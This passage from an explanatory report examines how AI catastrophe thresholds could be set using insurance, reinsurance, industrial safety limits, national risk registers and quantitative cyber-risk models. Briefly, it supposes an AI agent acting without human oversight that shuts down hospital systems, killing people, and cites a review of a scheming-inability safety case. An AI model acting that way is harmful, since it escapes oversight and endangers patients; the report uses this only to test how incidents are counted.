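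A bond's price still puts an upper limit on the loss investors expect, but the limit is loose. For the German flood bond, it is 1.95% a year, ten times the modelled expected loss. If investors bought a bond against a $200 billion AI disaster at a spread of 3%, we could infer that they put the yearly chance below about 3%, but not whether they put it at one in 50 or one in 5,000.

### What the 200-year standard protects

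Solvency II, the European Union's rules on insurers' capital, requires insurers to be able to survive a 200-year loss. The 0.5% yearly chance of ruin that it allows covers all of an insurer's risks combined, including falling share prices and unpaid debts as well as storms, and takes into account that these rarely all happen at once.

Other regulators use different return periods. American capital rules use a 100-year loss for hurricanes and earthquakes, and Canada expects insurers to prepare for a 500-year earthquake. In the invented table, the 100-year and 200-year losses are both $50 billion, but the 500-year loss is $200 billion. The choice depends on how often a regulator will tolerate an insurer's failure and how much capital it will make customers pay for. An insurer that always held exactly the European minimum would still have an 18% chance of at least one ruinous year over 40 years.

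The standard also depends on the company's size. A 200-year loss might be $30 million for a small insurer and several billion dollars for a global reinsurer. The smaller loss could bankrupt the small insurer with little effect outside one county. Solvency II is meant to ensure that policyholders get paid, and it does that reasonably well, but it doesn't identify the point at which a loss becomes a catastrophe for society.

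AI regulators also couldn't simply borrow the 0.5%, because few people would find the same probability equally acceptable for events of very different severity. At a 0.5% chance each year, an event that kills 50 people causes an average of one death every four years, while one that kills 7 million causes an average of 35,000 deaths a year.

### One event or two?

Most catastrophe contracts pay per event, so reinsurers usually define an event with an hours clause, which combines all losses from the same hazard within a fixed period. The period is typically 72 hours for a hurricane and 168 hours for a flood or earthquake, and the insurer can often choose when it starts.

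Suppose a reinsurer covers $400 million of an insurer's losses above $100 million, and a river floods twice in ten days. If each flood costs the insurer $90 million, the insurer wants to count them as one event, because it would then collect $80 million instead of nothing. But if each flood costs $450 million, the insurer wants to count them as two events, because it would then collect $350 million for each flood instead of $400 million in total, if the contract lets it use the limit again.

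The most expensive dispute of this kind followed the September 11 attacks. In July 2001, companies controlled by the developer Larry Silverstein had leased the World Trade Center and arranged $3.55 billion of insurance per occurrence. Silverstein argued that the two plane strikes were two occurrences, worth $7.1 billion, while the insurers argued that they were one. Most of the insurers had agreed to provide cover but had not yet issued a final policy, so the courts had to decide which draft wording bound each insurer.

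One draft treated all losses from "one series of similar causes" as a single occurrence, so the insurers bound by it owed one payment. The other draft did not define an occurrence, and in December 2004 a jury decided that the attacks were two occurrences for nine insurers without the definition. Nobody disagreed about what had happened, and the count differed because of the policy wording. Under the rulings, Silverstein could recover at most about $4.6 billion.

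The severity thresholds in California and New York apply to a "single incident", but their definitions include no time limit, area or test of common cause. Suppose an AI agent acting without human oversight shuts down hospital systems in two cities an hour apart, and 30 people die in each. The 60 deaths pass the threshold only if the two shutdowns count as one incident. An hours clause would settle this case but would work badly for a pathogen that spreads for months. A test of common cause, like the one in the World Trade Center draft, would suit AI better because one model or one attacker could cause many separate losses.

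In 2024 the English Court of Appeal had to apply reinsurance wording meant for storms to a pandemic. It decided that the COVID-19 outbreak could count as one catastrophe under contracts with a 168-hour clause. If a business had to close within the chosen 168 hours, the income it lost afterwards counted too. Legislators could avoid years of similar litigation by adding a sentence or two on how to count incidents.

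### Where private cover stops

Private insurers can absorb very large losses from natural disasters. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts insurers' average annual property loss from these disasters at $171 billion worldwide. Private insurers cover only much smaller losses from terrorism and nuclear accidents, and governments have stepped in.

| Source of money | Amount |
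|---|---|
| Capital of the world's reinsurers, September 2025 | About $760 billion, by Aon's estimate |
| Catastrophe bonds outstanding, November 2026 | $67.6 billion |
| Loss at which the US terrorism guarantee can start to pay | $200 million of insured losses in a year |
| Cap on the US terrorism programme | $100 billion of insured losses in a year |
| Private insurance for one US nuclear site | $500 million |
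| Total available for one US nuclear accident | About $16 billion |

The $760 billion also has to back car, liability and other insurance, so reinsurers would not risk all of it on one disaster. S&P Global Ratings' *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control* estimates that a group of large reinsurers pays about 20% of the industry's catastrophe losses over the long term. At that share, the group would pay $40 billion for a natural disaster with $200 billion of insured losses. S&P forecasts that the group will make about $51 billion before tax in 2026 if catastrophe losses stay within its $21.5 billion budget. The group could therefore probably pay its share of such a disaster out of one good year's profits, although that share might rise above 20% in a loss that large.

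Reinsurers began excluding terrorism soon after the September 11 attacks because they had no idea how to price the next attack, even though the attacks had cost insurers far less than $200 billion. Congress created the federal guarantee in 2002. Under the current rules, each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance covered, and the government then pays 80% of the rest. Once total losses reach $100 billion, neither the government nor insurers that have paid their share owe anything more, and policyholders bear the remaining loss unless Congress acts.

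Congress raised the amount that triggers the guarantee from $100 million in 2015 to $200 million in 2020. It did so to make private insurers carry more of the risk, not because a $150 million attack had become less serious.

Insurance for American nuclear power has a similar history. In 1957 private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover per reactor, and Congress added $500 million of public money. Private insurers now provide $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of every other reactor must contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor. Most of the available money would therefore come from the nuclear industry after an accident. Congress decides how to handle any damages above the combined total.

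### Could the limit of insurance be a severity threshold?

An insurer's refusal to cover a loss looks like useful evidence of where catastrophe begins. The people refusing have their own money at stake, and beyond that point taxpayers or victims have to pay. But insurers refuse risks for several reasons, and size is only one of them. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reduce a classic list by the economist Baruch Berliner to six conditions for insuring a risk:

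- losses happen by chance
- insurers can estimate their probability and size
- losses are largely independent of each other
- the largest possible loss has a limit
- customers can afford a premium that insurers will accept
- policyholders don't cause losses deliberately or become careless because they have insurance

A catastrophe caused by a widely used AI model would do badly on several of these. Nobody has enough data to estimate its probability. A developer's own decisions about safety would affect the risk, and an insurer might struggle to observe them. Losses would also be correlated, because a fault in one model could harm thousands of companies that use it. Leung and colleagues consider this dependence on a few models the only truly new problem for insurers among the AI risks they studied. Willard (2026), in *Interconnected systemic risks highlight need to expand ILS capacity*, reports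 that Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics have a similar concern about AI and supply chains.

Insurers can always limit their own largest loss by capping what they pay, but victims still suffer the harm above the cap.

The limit of insurance fails as a severity threshold because it changes for reasons unrelated to harm. The catastrophe bond market grew by 10% between the end of 2025 and late November 2026, but this growth did not make any disaster less harmful. The limit also varies by hazard. Private insurers will pay far more for a hurricane than for a nuclear accident, so a threshold based on their limits would treat a $2 billion nuclear accident as catastrophic but not a $50 billion storm.

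It also misses disasters like the Bhola cyclone, which kill many people but cause little insured loss. Insurers exclude some quite small losses, such as ordinary flood damage under standard American home policies, because too many neighbours would claim at once.

A government can still use the limit of private cover to judge when it might have to pay for a disaster. The terrorism guarantee can start paying at $200 million, a fifth of California's $1 billion threshold. It is capped at $100 billion, half the $200 billion at which OpenAI's higher threshold arguably starts. Like any attachment point, the guarantee's starting point and cap only determine who pays.

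### AI exclusions and AI cover

Most insurance policies were written before insurers worried about AI, so they neither explicitly cover nor exclude losses from it. Insurers had the same problem with cyberattacks. After NotPetya led to claims on ordinary property policies, Lloyd's required its members to state clearly whether their policies covered cyber losses.

Many insurers are now excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which builds models and writes standard policy wording, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. One version excludes any injury or damage "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", and a narrower one excludes only claims such as defamation in advertising. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion of its own. Interest in such exclusions was still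 growing in July 2026, according to Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

These exclusions apply to losses of any size. A $20,000 claim over a chatbot's defamatory advert and a $20 billion accident could both fall outside the same policy, which is more evidence that an uninsured loss isn't necessarily catastrophic.

*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports a warning from John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Doyle has an interest in keeping it available, but his concern is reasonable. If an employee uses an AI assistant to draft a faulty engineering plan and a bridge collapses, the insurer and the engineering firm could argue for years about whether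 the loss arose out of AI. Policies that don't mention AI could also lead to disputes, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), which describes a market with no clear standard.

A small market for AI insurance is developing. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older types of policy and exclusions. Since 2018, Munich Re has covered losses from AI models that become less accurate. The start-up Armilla, backed by Lloyd's insurers, covers AI errors, including false statements by chatbots, and the cyber insurer Coalition helps customers respond to deepfakes. Leung and colleagues' comparison relies on what insurers advertise, so it may overstate what they would pay.

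The new policies have low limits. Armilla has advertised up to $25 million and another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), up to $50 million. The higher limit is a twentieth of California's $1 billion threshold and one four-thousandth of $200 billion. The policies also mainly cover business losses rather than mass casualties. Many property insurers stopped covering communicable disease after COVID-19, so their policies would also exclude losses from a pathogen made with AI.

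### Should AI developers have to buy insurance?

Some people want governments to reverse insurers' retreat from AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policies to build an American AI insurance market, mainly so that businesses will adopt AI faster. Others hope insurance will make AI developers more careful.

Trout (2025) argues in detail for compulsory insurance in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the largest disasters affect its decisions too little. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets takes a one-in-1,000 risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $20 million. An insurer that had to pay part of the rest would have a reason to inspect the developer, demand safeguards and charge more for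 dangerous behaviour.

Trout thinks a broad requirement to buy ordinary liability insurance would work poorly. His preferred mandate covers only catastrophic risks and encourages the largest developers to share one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they would own together. Without competitors, that insurer would have less reason to underprice the risk to win customers. Developers could not use an insurer owned by a single company, because that company would mostly be insuring itself. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research.

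The sceptics Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have collected cases in which insurers failed to make customers more careful, underpriced cover to gain business, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw similar lessons for AI from cyber insurance. Trout accepts that insurance sometimes makes people less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. But he disagrees with the sceptics about how often insurers can outweigh this effect, and argues that they are most likely to do so for rare catastrophes, where ordinary market pressure does little to make companies careful.

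An insurer of AI developers would have too few customers to learn from claims which safeguards work, the way car insurers do. If five developers each had a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, an insurer covering all five would expect one claim every 200 years. It would have to rely on inspections, near misses and models, the same evidence a government regulator would use. The insurer might use that evidence better because it would lose money if it was wrong, but only up to the policy limit. With a $10 billion limit, it would lose the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $1,000 billion one, so it would have no financial reason to make the larger one less likely than the smaller.

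Pooling money after an accident, as nuclear operators do, would allow a higher limit than insurers are willing to sell. But the American nuclear scheme spreads a cost of up to $16 billion over more than 90 reactors. Five AI developers would each have to promise more than $3 billion to match that total, which would cover only 8% of a $200 billion loss.

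## Who decides how much harm is too much?

A catastrophe model can estimate that a chemical plant has a one-in-5,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 50 people, but whether the plant should stay open also depends on how useful it is, what a safer one would cost, and how much worse people think one large accident is than many small ones. Regulators of dangerous industries have faced these questions for decades, and some have written down their answers as numbers.

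### The limit from Canvey Island

Safety regulators often use an F-N curve, an exceedance curve for deaths that plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill N or more people. For example, a plant might have three possible accidents. A fire would kill 2 people and has a rate of 0.002 a year, an explosion would kill 20 and has a rate of 0.0003, and a toxic cloud would kill 200 and has a rate of 0.0001. With deaths on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical, the curve starts at 0.0024, the combined rate of all three. It stays flat up to 2 deaths, drops to 0.0004, stays flat up to 20 deaths, drops to 0.0001, and ends at 200 deaths.

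A regulator can then draw a limit on the same chart and treat the risk as too high if the curve rises above it anywhere. The limit is a decision about how much risk to accept, so accident records can't disprove it in the way that better data could disprove the curve, which is an estimate.

Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set a single point instead of a line. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) proposes treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency at one industrial site is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The imaginary plant meets this limit, because only the toxic cloud would kill that many people and its frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year.

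HSE took this figure from a political decision. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a public inquiry in the 1970s into whether to revoke permission for a new oil refinery near Canvey Island, on the Thames, led to a study of the danger from the area's industrial sites. Parliament discussed the results, and ministers decided that the risk, after some improvements, was just tolerable. HSE based its criterion on that judgement. *Recommendations on land use*, from the board that investigated the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, states that decisions about societal risk "necessarily entail political judgements".

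California and New York also use the figure of 50 people, but they don't attach a frequency to it. HSE takes into account how likely 50 deaths are, and will tolerate a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of them if the operator has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The limit applies to each site separately. Britain has had about 1,400 major hazard sites, and if every one were exactly at the limit, the country would expect an accident with at least 50 deaths every three or four years. Anyone setting a similar limit for AI would have to say whether it covered one model, one company or the whole industry. Koessler and colleagues describe a related change in American rocket launch regulation. Regulators had allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast), and replaced these limits with one of 100 in a million for all three combined.

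The "intolerable" limit has also been less binding in practice than the word suggests. HSE later estimated that about 50 British sites exceeded the limit, but its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing improvements where the only concern is risk to society as a whole.

### How much rarer should a larger accident be?

To turn a single point into a line, a regulator has to decide how quickly the permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, gives the general formula:

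permitted frequency of N or more deaths = C / N^α.

C is the permitted frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α is the slope. With a slope of 1, which engineers call risk neutral, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. With a slope of 2, it must be a hundred times as rare. Engineers call this risk averse because it treats one accident with 1,000 deaths as worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each.

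The Dutch limit for industrial sites has a slope of 2 and a C of one in 1,000. The table compares it with a line of slope 1 drawn through HSE's point. That line is only an illustration, since HSE does not say how to apply its criterion to other numbers of deaths.

| Deaths | HSE's point, extended with a slope of 1 | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 200 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40 million |
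| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 25 billion |

The imaginary plant met HSE's criterion but fails the extended version, because its toxic cloud is twice as likely as the line allows for 200 deaths. Under the Dutch limit, its fire is too frequent as well.

TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* reports that national limits on societal risk differ by a factor of more than 100, and suggests that the Dutch limit is so strict that its merits are questionable. According to TU Delft, the Dutch treat their limit as a reference value. Officials may approve a site that exceeds it if they give reasons, and they must justify the risk even from a site within the limit.

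Koessler and colleagues cite a survey with an even wider range. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly chance that regulators called acceptable ranged from one in a million, for moving dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. British and Swiss engineers know much the same things about how chemicals burn and poison people, so evidence about accidents is unlikely to explain this 100,000-fold gap. Most of it probably comes from different views about safety, cost and who should bear the risk.

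There are reasonable arguments for and against setting the slope so that each death counts for more in a large accident. A thousand deaths in one town can overwhelm hospitals, ruin the local economy and destroy trust in an industry, so the harm may be more than a thousand times that of one death. But each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one, and the money used to prevent one very rare disaster might save more people if it were spent on road safety.

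The slope of the limit is different from the tail index, which describes how quickly real disasters become rarer as they get larger. Where a hazard breaks the limit depends on both. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail index of about 0.62 for epidemics, which implies that epidemics with ten times as many deaths are about a quarter as common. If a hazard with that index exactly meets a limit with a slope of 1 at 200,000 deaths, it will exceed the limit by a factor of 2.4 at 2 million deaths and 5.8 at 20 million. Checking such a hazard only at a low severity threshold would miss the sizes at which its risk is least tolerable.

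Regulators also limit the risk to any one person. Many set the limit at a one-in-a-million chance of death per year, which HSE regards as very low. Such a limit would do little about a global catastrophe. If an AI-assisted pandemic had a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a million people, the average person's yearly risk of dying in it would be about one in 8 million. That is well within the limit, even though the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year.

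### A criticism of F-N limits

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in 1997 that limit lines can lead to inconsistent decisions, because a site fails if its curve crosses the line at a single point, however good the rest of the curve is. Two invented sites, judged against the extended HSE line, illustrate the problem. The first has one possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 0.00012 a year. The line allows 0.0001, so the site fails, with an average of 0.012 deaths a year. The second site can have accidents that kill 1, 10 or 100 people, with frequencies of 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.0001 a year. Its curve touches the line but never crosses it, so the site passes, even though its average of 0.028 deaths a year is more than twice that of the first.

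Defenders accept that the method has faults. TÜV Rheinland replies that a limit line shows clearly how frequency and size are related, and that a steep one encourages engineers to choose designs that can't cause a very large accident. HSE calls the method helpful "if used sensibly" and when little else is available. The criticism seems right if the line is used as an automatic pass or fail, but it is weaker against the Dutch practice of using the line to decide who must give an explanation. A regulator can also calculate average deaths separately.

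HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial sites, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying it to an AI catastrophe, such as one involving an engineered pathogen, would stretch it much further.

### Where the AI thresholds fall on official scales

Governments also grade disasters by severity alone. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) scores each risk from 0 to 5 on seven kinds of impact, including harm to people, economic damage and disruption of essential services, and combines these into an overall score from 1 to 5. The UK government gives these examples for three of the measures:

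| Level | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

California's and New York's threshold is level 3, or "moderate", on this scale. Fifty deaths is near the bottom of that level, and $1 billion (roughly £750 million) is near the top. The lower of OpenAI's two thresholds is in the same place. Its higher one, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, is level 5 on both measures. COVID-19, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, is also level 5 on both. Google DeepMind and the EU AI Act give no figures, so their thresholds can't be placed on the scale.

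*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also defines severe harm using figures that don't match on the scale. Its figures of $1 billion and 100 deaths start at level 3, but its figure of thousands of casualties starts at level 5.

British officials mainly grade harm within the United Kingdom, a country of about 70 million people, so the threshold for their top level, 5, is low for a technology used worldwide. That level also has no upper limit, so an explosion that killed 1,100 people and a pandemic that killed 10 million would both score 5.

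The British government considers disruption to essential services, as well as deaths and money, when it grades a risk. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), from the UK government, explains that officials raised their rating for a water supply failure to level 5 after finding that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought. A cyberattack that cut off a city's water for weeks might therefore count as catastrophic in Britain even if it killed only 30 people and did little damage to property, which would put it below California's threshold.

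The register also gives the likelihood of each scenario. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the July 2026 edition rates cyberattacks on data centres and on water systems as moderate, with a likelihood of 5–25% over two years, the period used for malicious acts. Officials give a catastrophic pandemic the same range over five years, equivalent to about 1–6% a year. These figures help emergency planners decide what to prepare for. They aren't limits on acceptable risk, because a pandemic isn't an activity that the government can permit or refuse.

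The nuclear industry uses the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which has seven levels, each meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Its general description lists at least one death from radiation at level 4 and several at level 5, but the top two levels depend mainly on how much radioactive material escapes. Chernobyl and the 2011 accident at Fukushima are both level 7, although nobody at Fukushima died of acute radiation sickness.

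None of the AI thresholds has a clear place on INES, because the scale doesn't count financial losses and gives little weight to deaths when rating the worst accidents. But it shows that severity can also be defined by the amount of radioactive material released. Engineers can estimate that amount within days, while the number of deaths it causes may be disputed for decades. Some AI developers similarly define a weapon by its type instead of its death toll.

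### The price of a death in a two-part threshold

A threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage appears to treat one death as equal to $20 million in damage. The figure is $100 million for a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $100 billion, and also for OpenAI's higher threshold if that starts at 2,000 deaths and $200 billion.

American agencies have an official number to compare these with, the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million. It is based on what people will give up for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001, and cautioned that this was not the value society or a court would put on a real person's life.

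| | 50 deaths or $1 billion | 1,000 deaths or $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Implied dollars per death | $20 million | $100 million |
| Compared with $13.7 million | 1.5 times | 7.3 times |
| Damage equal to the deaths, at $13.7 million each | $685 million | $13.7 billion |
| Deaths equal to the damage, at $13.7 million each | 73 | 7,300 |

California's two figures are close to the official value, probably by accident, since the legislature halved the number of people without changing the dollar amount. The upper pair is much further from it. To match 1,000 deaths at the official value, the money threshold would need to be about $14 billion. Matching the two thresholds by how often natural disasters exceed them in the loss records gave a similar answer, nearer $10 billion than $100 billion. The agreement is a coincidence, because one method measures what Americans will pay for safety and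 the other measures how often disasters happen.

The official value may not suit mass casualties. Economists estimate it largely from small, separate risks, such as the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs. It leaves out whatever makes 1,000 deaths in a day worse than 1,000 deaths spread over a year. HSE thinks higher values are appropriate for risks to which people are especially averse, but gives no general figure. For a site with one possible accident, a limit with a slope of 2 implies a large adjustment, giving each death in a 1,000-death accident 20 times the weight of each death in a 50-death accident.

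The price the British register implies for a death also rises with severity, because the threshold for deaths goes up about fivefold with each level while the threshold for money goes up tenfold. Level 2 starts at 9 deaths or £10 million, which is about £1 million a death. Level 5 starts just above 1,000 deaths or at £10 billion, which is about £10 million a death. Whoever designed the scale may just have wanted convenient bands.

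California's figure is distorted further because the law counts a serious injury the same as a death, while the US Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as serious at about a tenth of a death. At that rate, an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would pass the threshold with about $73 million of harm. Property damage would have to be almost 14 times as large to pass the threshold.

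A more basic problem is that a rule joined by "or" doesn't combine deaths and damage into one total. An attack that killed 45 people and did $900 million of damage would fall short of both state thresholds, while one that killed 51 people and damaged nothing would meet the threshold for deaths. At $13.7 million a death, the total harm is about $1.5 billion in the first attack and $700 million in the second. The $20 million figure is therefore the ratio between two separate limits, and the people who wrote them need not have valued a death at that amount.

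Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found the same fault when they tested a severity scale on ten AI incidents. Two of the incidents, involving sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, scored level 3 out of 5 in several categories. Neither reached level 4 in any category, and the scale had no way to add scores across categories.

A legislature could fix this by adding up the fraction of each limit that an event reaches:

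deaths / 50 + damage / $1 billion ≥ 1.

The attack with 45 deaths and $900 million of damage scores 1.8 and passes the threshold. But this rule really would set the price of a death at $20 million, and legislators would have to defend that figure, which they can avoid doing under an "or" rule.

### What happened to the proposal for AI risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI companies should make such choices openly by setting a limit on the probability of a given harm and using it to help decide which model abilities need safeguards. A company that sets its capability thresholds separately might accept a far higher chance of mass death from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. Expressing both limits in the same units would let it compare the two risks. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to find that a risk is high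 and then decide that it is acceptable after all.

The limit also creates a temptation to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an estimate among several people. For a biological attack, one might assess how much a model helps with planning, another how much it helps with acquiring materials, and so on to release. This makes it harder for any one person to steer the total, but if five assessors each choose a probability a third too low, the combined probability is still 87% too low.

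Regulators have mostly set limits on harm by copying other industries, sometimes by looking at the risks people already accept, and only rarely by weighing costs against benefits. In one exception, shipping regulators calculated how much economic benefit aviation provides for each death it causes, using airlines' revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. This method would suit AI badly because an AI company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery made with its model.

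Companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues advised them to while risk estimates remain poor. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to say when severe risks would be intolerable, but they were allowed to define this by model capabilities alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that most still do, using capabilities as a stand-in for the likelihood and severity of harm.

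*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company's framework 7% on setting a risk tolerance. The framework doesn't state how much risk the company will accept, so readers have to infer this from descriptions of what a dangerous model could do. The evaluation recommends stating a maximum for each kind of risk, ideally as a probability and a severity.

DeepMind says society should decide what counts as severe. That is right in principle, since the people who would be harmed have no vote in the company. But DeepMind is releasing models before society has decided. The reviewers of its safety case argued that, until there is a consensus, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm it means. A legislature could still replace that figure later.

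### When severity has to be enough

A severity threshold can be complete without a probability attached. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack at one in 100,000 and a critic puts it at one in 1,000. They could not settle the disagreement within their lifetimes by looking at the record of past attacks. But they might easily agree that the attack would kill thousands of people if it succeeded. A rule based on severity lets a regulator act on that agreement, and gives the developer nothing to gain from a low estimate of the probability.

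HSE accepts this reasoning in some cases. It says officials may need to focus more on an accident's consequences than on its likelihood when uncertainty is great. It also says society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". HSE demands stricter precautions when harm would be irreversible or affect future generations.

Public concern can lead a government to regulate an activity even when a fatal accident is unlikely and would kill few people. After four young people drowned on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing companies that run adventure activities for the young. HSE notes that the historical risk of death was low and that Britain normally reserves licensing for activities such as making explosives or running nuclear plants. The government acted mainly because people expected a very high standard of care from anyone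 in charge of children, rather than because of the number of deaths.

Ignoring probability is a problem because almost anything could contribute to a disaster. A model that explains basic chemistry might conceivably help someone kill 50 people. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies which consider only whether harm is possible may set their capability thresholds too strictly. HSE similarly warns that worst cases can bear little resemblance to reality, and that rules built on them can lead to precautions that cost far more than they are worth. In practice a company has to screen out far-fetched cases. OpenAI does this by requiring a plausible path to severe harm, but deciding what is plausible takes a rough judgement of probability.

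A threshold based on severity alone therefore works best for the largest harms. Few model abilities could plausibly lead to a million deaths, so a rule covering all of them would restrict relatively little. For harms that large, probability estimates are also least reliable and mistakes are hardest to undo. Far more abilities could plausibly lead to 50 deaths, and a company that treated them all alike could not decide which to work on first.

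## Have these methods been applied to harm from AI?

Researchers have built models of harm from AI that resemble catastrophe models, but the most developed ones estimate the average yearly cost of cybercrime, not the chance of a single disaster that causes 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that evidence on catastrophic AI risk comes mainly from capability tests and expert assessments, with limited real-world exposure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes risk modelling for advanced AI as being at an early stage, and finds little research on the limits of using expert estimates where numbers are missing.

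### From a ransomware gang to a yearly loss

The most detailed attempt comes mainly from SaferAI, a research organisation that studies how to manage AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from amateurs redirecting invoice payments to governments stealing secrets. Each model multiplies four factors:

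expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Their fullest example is a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million to spend. The gang breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom averaging about $100,000. Murray and colleagues first estimated how many such gangs would exist if AI gave attackers no real help. They started with the number of "affiliates", the groups that carry out attacks with rented ransomware, and narrowed that number down.

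| Step | Assumed share | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| All affiliates | – | 700 |
| Gangs of about ten people | About a third | 200 |
| Attack companies of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Both steal and encrypt data | 40% | 32 |
| Break in through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

They put the plausible range at 1 to 40 gangs. They judged that a gang had the staff for about 150 attempts a year, but their reading of past attacks suggested 350. They settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

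To estimate the chance of success, the model splits the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. Every step has to work, so the model multiplies their probabilities, and the effect of a little help with each step compounds. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, it succeeds 3.1% of the time. Raising each step to 60% raises the overall chance to 7.8%, about two and a half times as high.

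Murray and colleagues then used two sets of hacking problems to connect these factors to something that AI evaluators can measure. Cybench has 40 competition puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers showed experts problems of increasing difficulty and asked them to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems up to that level.

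Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. For each factor and level of difficulty, the experts each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and how confident they were in that range. They then discussed the answers online and estimated again. This is a lot of work, since ten factors and five levels of difficulty require up to 50 sets of estimates per expert.

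The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the problems became harder. A few very high estimates pulled the average increase in total risk above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. One expert gave a figure only a third of the no-AI baseline, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

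Murray and colleagues used human experts only for the ransomware model. For the other eight models, they asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts, and one human reviewed the answers. When they tested this method on the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

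Seven of the nine models showed that the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss. The other two, on espionage and on ransomware against large companies, showed a fall. The simulated experts thought AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but part of the fall comes from how the model calculates averages. For quantities, it uses

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

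Suppose the most likely number of attacks in the baseline is 10, with limits of 2 and 60, which gives an average of 17. If a simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely number to 12 but gives narrower limits of 6 and 18, the average falls to 12. The modelled number of attacks therefore drops by nearly 30%, even though the expert expected AI to increase it.

### What a loss figure from this model means

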